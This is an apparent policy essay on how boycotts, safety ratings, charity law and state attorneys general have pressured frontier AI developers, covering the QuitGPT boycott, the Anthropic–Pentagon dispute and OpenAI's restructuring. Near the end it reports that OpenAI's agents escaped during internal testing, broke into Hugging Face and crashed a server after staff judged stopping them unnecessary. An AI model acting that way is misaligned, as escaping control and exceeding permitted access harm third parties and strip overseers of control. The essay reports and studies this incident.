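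Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models and let customers add whatever safety controls they need. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as the one on whether users can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. But it does not explain why Mistral has yet to publish the framework it promised in Seoul.

A harder problem is that a company's documents can earn it marks that its conduct would not. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify most of what companies tell it, or distinguish a company with poor practices from one that says little about good ones. In December 2026, two new projects tested the models themselves instead. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety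 Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker of how models behave when they act on their own as agents.

The tracker comes from the security company Gray Swan. Whitehead reports that it found large differences between leading models, and that open models, which anyone can download, did worst. Gray Swan has its own conflict of interest, since its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Tests like these can't show whether a company would stop at a dangerous threshold or how it would treat an employee who raised the alarm, so they complement the institute's index.

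Ranking companies can also make the best of a bad group look safe. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) begins by saying that independent experts rate Anthropic the safest AI company in the world. Those experts had given it a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety. They had also criticised its military work, including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children. Krishan meant to highlight the contradiction, but many readers will remember the ranking. One reviewer complained of "safety-washing", in which companies sell their products as safer than the alternatives when the products barely differ on the largest risks.

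The institute can reply that it grades against fixed standards and has never given any company more than a C+. It could make the message clearer by capping each company's overall grade at its grade for existential safety. Under that rule, Anthropic and OpenAI would have tied for first place in July 2026 with a D+, and six of the nine companies would have failed.

### Who uses the grades

Journalists are the most visible users of the index. Newspapers around the world have covered every edition, and a bad headline can embarrass a company in front of its own staff. There is little public evidence that business customers choose a supplier based on its grade, and the boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026 arose from a different dispute.

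Investors do respond to some ratings. In 2016 the research company Morningstar began rating more than 20,000 investment funds on sustainability, from one globe to five. Samuel Hartzmark and Abigail Sussman (2019), in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, estimated that the lowest-rated funds lost more than $12 billion as a result and the highest-rated gained more than $24 billion. But those investors could easily switch to a similar fund with more globes. Investors in frontier developers have only a few companies to choose from, and most have been betting on rapid growth. Investor pressure may increase as Anthropic and others sell shares to the public, because pension funds and other large shareholders often have rules about risk that early backers did not have.

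Insurers have a more direct interest in safety because they pay when something goes wrong. If they charged careless developers more, those developers would bear some of the expected cost of an accident in advance. So far many have preferred to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to find out which developer is safest. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, sells cover for AI agents, but it has them tested against its own standard rather than relying on published grades. Insurance also can't do much about the worst outcomes, because no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions.

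There is clearer evidence that lawmakers have influenced the index than the reverse. In 2026 staff gave reviewers a summary of the duties in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law that requires independent audits, to help them judge what companies should already be doing. Governments are beginning to demand the access that the institute lacks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. It also describes three bills in Congress that would let the government test advanced models and block dangerous ones.

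An auditor inside a company can check claims that the institute has to take on trust, but how honestly the auditor reports depends heavily on who chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory hired its own pollution auditor, and the auditors routinely reported illegal emissions as just below the limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit, and the factories responded by polluting less.

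## The ChatGPT boycott of early 2026

In early 2026 many people switched chatbots because of a dispute over military contracts, though few had ever chosen one by its safety grade. A campaign called QuitGPT was already urging people to leave ChatGPT when, on 27 February, the Pentagon dropped Anthropic for refusing to lift two limits on military use of its chatbot, Claude. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Unusually many Americans deleted ChatGPT that weekend, and OpenAI tightened the contract on the Monday.

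### How the campaign met the contract

The QuitGPT boycott began over party politics. Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, dates it to January 2026. Supporters objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a super PAC backing President Trump. They also objected that the immigration enforcement agency, ICE, screened recruits with a tool built on ChatGPT, a complaint made in a Guardian opinion piece that Transcend reposted. QuitGPT argued on its website that OpenAI was losing market share and spending far more than it earned, so a boycott could "push OpenAI over the edge" and discourage other executives from siding with Trump. By 19 February, a post by the actor Mark Ruffalo supporting the boycott had more than 40 million views, according to FNNews (2026).

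The military dispute had been developing separately. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the January and February dates from a court opinion.

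Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and, for now, weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. He did not object to foreign intelligence work or partly autonomous weapons, and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually be necessary. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label officials usually apply to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had sided with Amodei before announcing OpenAI's deal that night.

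The government argued that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses a tool it has bought. It also worried that a supplier that disapproved of a mission might build its model to refuse, and that commanders might find out in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and that current models are too unreliable to control weapons on their own.

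### What the two companies would allow

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the main contract terms, published on 28 February, and the wording added on 2 March.

| | Anthropic's condition | OpenAI's first terms | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, even where it is legal | No "unconstrained" monitoring of private information, as existing law defines the limits | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with data bought from companies |
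| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous, for now | None where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change announced |
| Intelligence agencies | Lawful foreign intelligence allowed | Lawful foreign intelligence allowed | Pentagon agencies such as the NSA need a new agreement |

The first two columns differ in who sets the limit. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more. OpenAI's first terms mostly repeated what the law and the Pentagon's own policy already required, which may be why the Pentagon could accept them within hours of dropping Anthropic.

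The amendment narrowed that difference on surveillance. Amodei had complained that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. OpenAI's new wording explicitly covers bought data. But it forbids only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so people could dispute whether it covers data that officials collect for another purpose. The Intercept (2026) found that the company's shifting explanations that week raised further questions about what it would do for the government.

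OpenAI also argues that its technical controls protect people better than a contract can. It runs the models on its own cloud with its own safeguards, and engineers with security clearance monitor their use. This is an advantage over a usage policy that nobody checks. OpenAI says a model confined to the cloud cannot power a fully autonomous weapon. I find that less convincing, because a drone with a data link could in principle use a model running somewhere else.

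### How many people left

The most quoted figure comes from the research company Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February, to about four times Friday's number. This figure doesn't show what share of users left. As an invented example, suppose 40 million Americans have the app and 40,000 (0.1%) delete it on an ordinary day. A 295% rise would mean 158,000 deletions, only 0.4% of users. Sensor Tower found that uninstalls over the four days to 3 March averaged three times their usual level. In the same example, that would mean 320,000 more deletions than normal, or 0.8% of users.

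News reports often compare the 295% figure with a "typical" rate of 9%. The 9% is the average daily change in the number of uninstalls, though readers could easily mistake it for the share of users who normally leave. It can't mean steady growth, since a number that rises 9% every day is 13 times as large after a month. Because daily counts fluctuate, the average change can be positive even when there is no overall growth. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 33% fall averages about +8%, although the count is back where it started.

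ChatGPT's downloads rose 14% on Friday, then fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, which left them about 6% below Thursday's level. Its daily US users also fell over the weekend, but only to 2% below the previous week. Claude's downloads rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days. Friday's rise mostly came before OpenAI announced its deal, so people were probably rewarding Anthropic's refusal or were curious, rather than boycotting OpenAI over the contract.

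Claude's growth looked dramatic partly because ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times larger. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60%. Claude was also already rising in Apple's App Store rankings. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it went from 42nd into the top ten after Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI for putting advertising in ChatGPT.

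The campaign's own totals are harder to interpret. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* reports that organisers claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel paid subscriptions, an unverified number. By 3 March the claim was that 1.5 million people had "taken action". Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) explains that this included anyone who had cancelled, shared a boycott message or registered on the website. QuitGPT's website defined taking action as sharing on social media or joining online, and people could do either without giving up ChatGPT or ever having used it.

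The total soon reached 2.5 million, and its meaning changed as people repeated it. Bhargava (2026), in *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott*, says 2.5 million people had deleted ChatGPT and switched to another model. A later newsletter, psstpsst, in *Raving Against the Machine*, credits the campaign with over four million cancelled subscriptions. Alberto puts ChatGPT's paying subscribers at roughly 50 million, so four million cancellations would be about 8% of them, a loss OpenAI's investors would have noticed.

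Even if all 2.5 million had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription for a full year, OpenAI would have lost only $600 million, or 2% of the roughly $30 billion it aimed to earn in 2026. Alberto's scenario more realistically assumes that few of those who left had been paying. If 10 million people left and 5% of them had been paying, the loss would be $120 million a year, or 0.4% of that target.

### What the spring figures add

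ChatGPT kept losing market share, but it had already been doing so for a year. According to Alberto, its share of the US mobile market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, mostly before anyone had heard of QuitGPT. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) puts its share of daily users among the seven leading apps at 38.7% in March, down from almost 52% six months earlier, an average loss of just over two points a month. If Alberto's figure of 42% for February comes from the same series, ChatGPT lost a little over three points in March, so the boycott can explain perhaps one point of that loss.

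ChatGPT could lose market share without losing users if the whole market grew. Apptopia found that Claude's daily users grew 167% in March while its share rose from roughly 4% to 10%. If both figures are right, the whole market grew by about 7%, which would leave ChatGPT with nearly as many daily users as in February. The shares are rounded, so the true change could be several per cent either way. ChatGPT's downloads rose 8% that month.

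Uninstalls of the app were still higher than a year earlier, by 413% in March and 132% in April, although some of that increase must reflect the app's larger number of users. Bonifield reports in *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* that ChatGPT was still gaining users in April, but more slowly. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fallen short of its revenue targets. The company had also missed a target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, which the boycott cannot explain because it had not yet begun.

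### Why OpenAI changed the contract

OpenAI's statement on the amendment does not mention the boycott and says the new wording was meant to make its principles "as clear as possible". Altman was more candid. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* quotes him as writing, "We shouldn’t have rushed to get this out on Friday", and Futurism reports that he later called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy". The company was clearly responding to criticism, but from several sources at once.

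Uninstalls surged two days before the amendment, so the boycott could have contributed to it. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) dates the protest at OpenAI's headquarters to 3 March, the day after the amendment, so the protest can't have caused it.

I think detailed criticism of the contract's text probably determined what OpenAI changed, while the uninstalls and the bad press made it act in days rather than weeks. QuitGPT had campaigned about Brockman's donation and ICE, and after the deal it attacked "killer robots and mass surveillance" in a statement quoted by Euronews (2026). The amendment did nothing about the donation, ICE or weapons. It closed one legal gap, in the use of bought data. Amodei had described that gap in public, and a lawyer or journalist reading the contract would look for it.

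Staff were another source of pressure. Before OpenAI made its deal, employees of OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, supporting Anthropic's two limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement a few days after the amendment. Losing an engineer costs a company far more than losing a $20-a-month subscriber, but the public record doesn't show whether Altman was thinking about his staff, his customers or the headlines that weekend.

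The concession was also easy to make. OpenAI says the Pentagon had told the company throughout that it did not intend to use the models for domestic surveillance. If so, both sides were putting in writing what they already expected to do.

QuitGPT's organisers have since turned to elections. Their campaign, *Bleeding the Future*, has brought together more than 50 grassroots groups to ask politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, the industry super PAC network that Brockman helps to fund.

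### When boycotts succeed

The historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter, argued in the Guardian that effective boycotts are narrow and easy, with a clear target and good alternatives. His examples were Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023. ChatGPT fits this description well, because users can switch to another chatbot in minutes at no cost. But the Nestlé boycott, over the marketing of baby formula in poor countries, took seven years to win an agreement, and campaigners resumed it four years later.

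Research on many boycotts suggests that publicity matters more than lost sales. Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) examined boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. It found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott attracted a lot of press coverage, and when their reputation or sales had already been declining. OpenAI met both conditions in February 2026. If the same pattern held, press coverage of the 295% figure may have affected the company more than the loss of users did.

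Boycotts' effects on sales are often brief. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, by Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu (2023), examined the food company Goya, whose chief executive had praised Trump in 2020. Critics called for a boycott, and supporters bought more to compensate. Sales rose by 22%, but the effect disappeared within three weeks. The same researchers found that Bud Light's sales fell by more than a quarter and stayed down. Many of Bud Light's regular drinkers were angry, and nearly identical beers were on the same shelf. QuitGPT was counting on similar anger among ChatGPT's users when it noted that they "skew young and progressive". By the spring, ChatGPT's case looked more like Goya's than Bud Light's, at least in total users.

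### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract and was shut out of other federal work. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the designation covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts and did not affect the vast majority of customers. He apologised for the angry tone of a leaked internal post and offered the military Claude at nominal cost during the changeover.

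Anthropic later described much larger losses. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports its claim that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. Its share prospectus warns of possible "material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that customers might delay or abandon purchases. Companies list even unlikely dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a company suing the government has reason to put its losses high, so the billions are an upper estimate.

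New consumer subscriptions could plausibly have made up for losing just the $200 million contract, which would take about 830,000 people paying $20 a month for a year. Each billion dollars of other lost business would take more than four million such subscribers to replace. Anthropic could afford to wait, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion. A smaller developer that relied on government work might not have survived the same refusal.

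The dispute had not ended by late November. Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

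On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

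### What customers reward

The response to Anthropic's refusal shows that customers will sometimes add to *B*, the commercial gain from being seen as careful. But the dispute was unusually easy to follow, because it involved two simple limits, a deadline, a furious president and a rival that took the contract the same night. Many of the people who switched disliked Trump and had reason to support anyone who defied him, so their choice doesn't show how much they care about AI safety.

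Less visible safety decisions seem to have had little effect on users. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause dangerous training in February 2026, the same month that Claude reached the top of the App Store. xAI released Grok 4 in 2025 without a safety report. Grok's share of the US mobile market rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in the year to January 2026, according to Alberto's figures. Users may have had other reasons to like both products, but neither company appears to have lost many customers over safety.

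Better information might help a little. In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira (2015) put either a Fair Trade label or a meaningless one on coffee in American grocery stores, and the real label raised sales by almost 10%. An app store could similarly show a developer's safety grade beside the download button. Such grades would do little for a campaigner who wants developers to stop building more powerful models, because QuitGPT's supporters could switch to Claude or Gemini, but no leading developer has stopped.

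## The campaign over OpenAI's change of corporate structure

QuitGPT's supporters could stop using ChatGPT, but they had no say in who governs OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did, because OpenAI began as a charity. In December 2024 the company announced a plan to end the charity's control. No American law on the safety of frontier models was in force, so campaigners asked the two attorneys general to stop the plan under charity law.

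### A charity in charge of a company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. By 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. Investors could buy stakes in the subsidiary, but their profits were capped. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. An early investor whose $10 million stake earned $5 billion would have kept $1 billion, and the nonprofit would have received the other $4 billion.

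Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) lists other safeguards that Altman described to Congress in 2023. Directors owed their legal duty to the mission, most of them were independent and held no equity, and the nonprofit would govern any AGI. OpenAI's charter also promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it.

Under the 2024 plan, the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. This company would run the whole business, and the charity would own shares in it and pay for work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI (2024) explained that in 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, but that major companies were now investing hundreds of billions in AI, and that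 investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares.

This argument is serious, because a charity that controls a laboratory too poor to train frontier models has little influence over how AGI turns out. But it explains why investors disliked the profit caps better than it explains why the charity had to give up control. The open letter made this point, and OpenAI itself later treated the caps and control as separate issues.

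### Why two attorneys general had power over OpenAI

A charity has no shareholders, and members of the public usually cannot sue one for straying from its purpose, so state attorneys general do that for them. OpenAI's charity is incorporated in Delaware. The attorney general there represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if incorporated elsewhere, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

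The campaigners relied partly on a 1991 Delaware case, *Oberly v. Kirby*, which held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. They argued that no price could justify selling control of a leading AI developer, because the charity could not buy as much influence over AGI with the money. In the letter, they compared the sale to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. OpenAI could answer that directors may choose how to pursue a mission, and that a better-funded company would pursue it more effectively. The attorneys general never had to test either argument in court, because OpenAI changed its plan.

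Campaigners could not have used this method against most other frontier developers. Google and Meta are ordinary companies, and Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start.

### The campaign and OpenAI's reversal

Criticism began as soon as OpenAI published its plan. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded charity would give the company too much leeway to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

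On 9 April 2025 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The coalition was concerned with the charity's money and independence as well as with AI safety. California had set a precedent in the 1990s, when it made the health insurer Blue Cross of California give about $3 billion to two new health foundations as it became a for-profit company.

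The "Not For Private Gain" letter followed on 17 April. Its signatories asked Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, to question OpenAI's directors about the plan and to keep the charity in control. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser, organised the letter and told the Associated Press, "I’m worried about who owns and controls this technology once it’s created". Ten former OpenAI employees signed, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, who had also signed "A Right to Warn". Law professors, AI researchers and three Nobel laureates signed too.

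On 11 April, twelve former employees also asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They said the company had used the charity's control over it to attract staff, and that ending that control would betray the mission. One of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of misleading employees about the agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company. Markov had since moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but the brief's main claim was about what OpenAI had told its recruits, which the former employees were well placed to know.

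OpenAI reversed course on 5 May. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, wrote that the charity would keep control, and that the board had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI dropped the profit caps in the same announcement. Ten days later, it told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the April petition advanced "serious misconceptions". Not for Private Gain (2025) replied that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" but needed more detail.

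In June the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published "The OpenAI Files", an online archive of concerns about the restructuring, directors' outside interests, Altman's conduct and the company's safety culture. The archive came too late to have caused the May reversal. It may have helped with the later negotiations over conflicts of interest, but much of it came from earlier press reports that the attorneys general could already read.

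### Musk's lawsuit and the subpoenas

Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018 and ran its rival xAI, sued in August 2024, alleging that OpenAI had broken its agreements by putting profit first. The News International reports that OpenAI published old messages to show that Musk had once supported a for-profit structure and had left after failing to get control. It also reports that Meta urged Bonta to block the plan. Musk and Meta both stood to gain if OpenAI slowed down.

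In March 2025 a federal judge refused to halt the restructuring but offered an early trial. After a trial in spring 2026, the jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk had to prove his own claims and was not suing on the public's behalf, so the verdict does not show that the campaigners were wrong about charity law.

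The lawsuit also led OpenAI to demand documents from its critics. NBC News reported in October 2025 that the company had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and Encode, whose staff had signed the April letter. Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy had served him at home, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53. Encode objected to the request, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the subpoena.

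Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and that the company wanted to know who was funding the groups that opposed it and whether Musk was coordinating them. Encode and the Midas Project said they had no money from Musk. OpenAI had some reason to ask, because Musk had funded the Future of Life Institute in 2015. But it did not need a campaigner's messages about a state bill to find out who funded the groups, and a small group has to spend time and money on lawyers to resist a subpoena, even if it succeeds. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great".

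### The terms of October 2025

At the end of October 2025, Bonta and Jennings agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for a list of promises. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity (now called the OpenAI Foundation) received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI gives the foundation's board sole power to appoint the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require protective measures, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must also give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees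 to give up its main powers, which gives the office time to go to court but no power to veto the change.

| Demand in the April 2025 letter | Result | What the terms provide |
|---|---|---|
| The charity keeps control | Partly met | It appoints the directors and has a say over safety, but does not manage the business |
| The mission comes before profit | Partly met | Only in safety and security decisions |
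| Attorneys general can enforce the mission | Partly met | Through the charity's remaining powers and the agreements themselves |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop and assist a rival | Partly met | The company must publish the charter, but the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation |
| Most directors have no interest in the company | Partly met | Most must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies |
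| Investors' profits stay capped | Refused | Everyone holds ordinary shares |
| AGI belongs to the charity | Refused | The charity has no special right to govern it |

OpenAI met one of the campaigners' requests in full by not going ahead with its December 2024 plan as written. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result "a substantial improvement" on that plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

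According to the same statement, a serious weakness in the foundation's control is that all but one of its eight directors also sat on the company's board, so the people who were supposed to supervise the company were mostly supervising themselves. Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in a year. This is a smaller threat than the overlapping boards, because if the foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining shares.

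The foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The campaigners fear this will make the safety committee favour speed. The warrant probably encourages risk more than speed, since OpenAI says the payout depends on the price at the end of the 15 years. Suppose one strategy would certainly multiply the price by eight, while another had an equal chance of multiplying it by sixteen or reducing it to zero. The foundation's ordinary shares would be worth the same on average under either strategy, but the warrant could pay out only under the second.

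### Who changed OpenAI's mind

The attorneys general probably had the most influence, because they could go to court to block the deal and OpenAI was short of time. SoftBank had said it might cut a planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. Even a 10% chance of losing $20 billion is an expected loss of $2 billion, 2,000 times the largest fine for a violation of SB 53. The Delaware Department of Justice says OpenAI kept the charity in control after "engagement and prompting" from Jennings and Bonta. The department has an interest in claiming credit, but OpenAI gave a similar account.

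Campaigners did not start either investigation. Jennings opened hers in October 2024, and Bonta's had lasted a year and a half by October 2025, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The campaign more plausibly influenced what the officials asked for. The April letter had stressed the charter's promise to stop and assist, and a lawyer in Jennings's office later called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The officials could have found the charter without help, but the letter gave them a detailed legal case and showed that prominent people would support them if they made it. OpenAI also credited "civic leaders", although it had a reason to thank them rather than Musk, whom it was fighting in court.

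Musk's clearest effect was on the value of the charity's stake. In early 2025 the press reported that the charity might receive a stake worth about $30 billion. In February Musk and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets. OpenAI's board refused, but after that a $30 billion valuation would have been very hard to defend. Growth in the company's value also explains part of the stake's increase to $130 billion. Not for Private Gain estimates that the original $30 billion was between 9% and 19% of the company. At the October valuation of $500 billion, the same share would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion, so receiving a larger share added between $35 billion and $85 billion to the stake's value.

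Investors got the ordinary shares they wanted, and the charity lost its right to profits above the caps. The investors accepted that the charity would appoint the board, which suggests that the December 2024 plan went further than OpenAI needed to raise money. But the charity's control was weaker than before, so this doesn't show that investors would have tolerated the original arrangement.

### Whether the safety terms have worked

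The safety committee has used its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information. Not for Private Gain (2026), a review of OpenAI's compliance, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. The committee already had this power before October 2025, so the agreement may have preserved a useful power rather than created one.

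A harder test came in summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. The review reports that on 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to an internal test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. Because the incident happened during internal testing, a committee that mainly reviews models just before release would have become involved too late. The agreement also covers model development, but part-time directors can supervise that only if someone keeps them informed.

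The review found no public sign that the foundation had staff to help the committee oversee the company. Taylor had testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization", which is hard to reconcile with the terms OpenAI had signed. OpenAI has also not revealed whether the committee reviewed its Pentagon contract. Of 20 promises, the review rated OpenAI compliant on five and potentially noncompliant on three. It could only presume compliance on eight because so little information is public. The review was written by people from Encode and another campaign group, who are not neutral, but a neutral reviewer would have lacked the same information.

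The foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It had held its new shares for only two months of 2025, and it has since planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year.

In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control very soon and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it enough. If Christiano stays off the company's board, the appointment meets Delaware's condition that, by late October 2026, at least two foundation directors serve only on the foundation's board.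 California's wording differs slightly and requires a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025.

Later that month OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI presented the decision as its own, so it is weak evidence that the committee intervened.

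Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In his November lawsuit, he calls the company a public nuisance and asks a judge to make it change its practices and give up profits from the risky practices. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta could bring such claims against a company that had never been a charity, but the 2025 agreement also entitles his office to quarterly meetings with OpenAI's senior executives, which it does not have with other developers.
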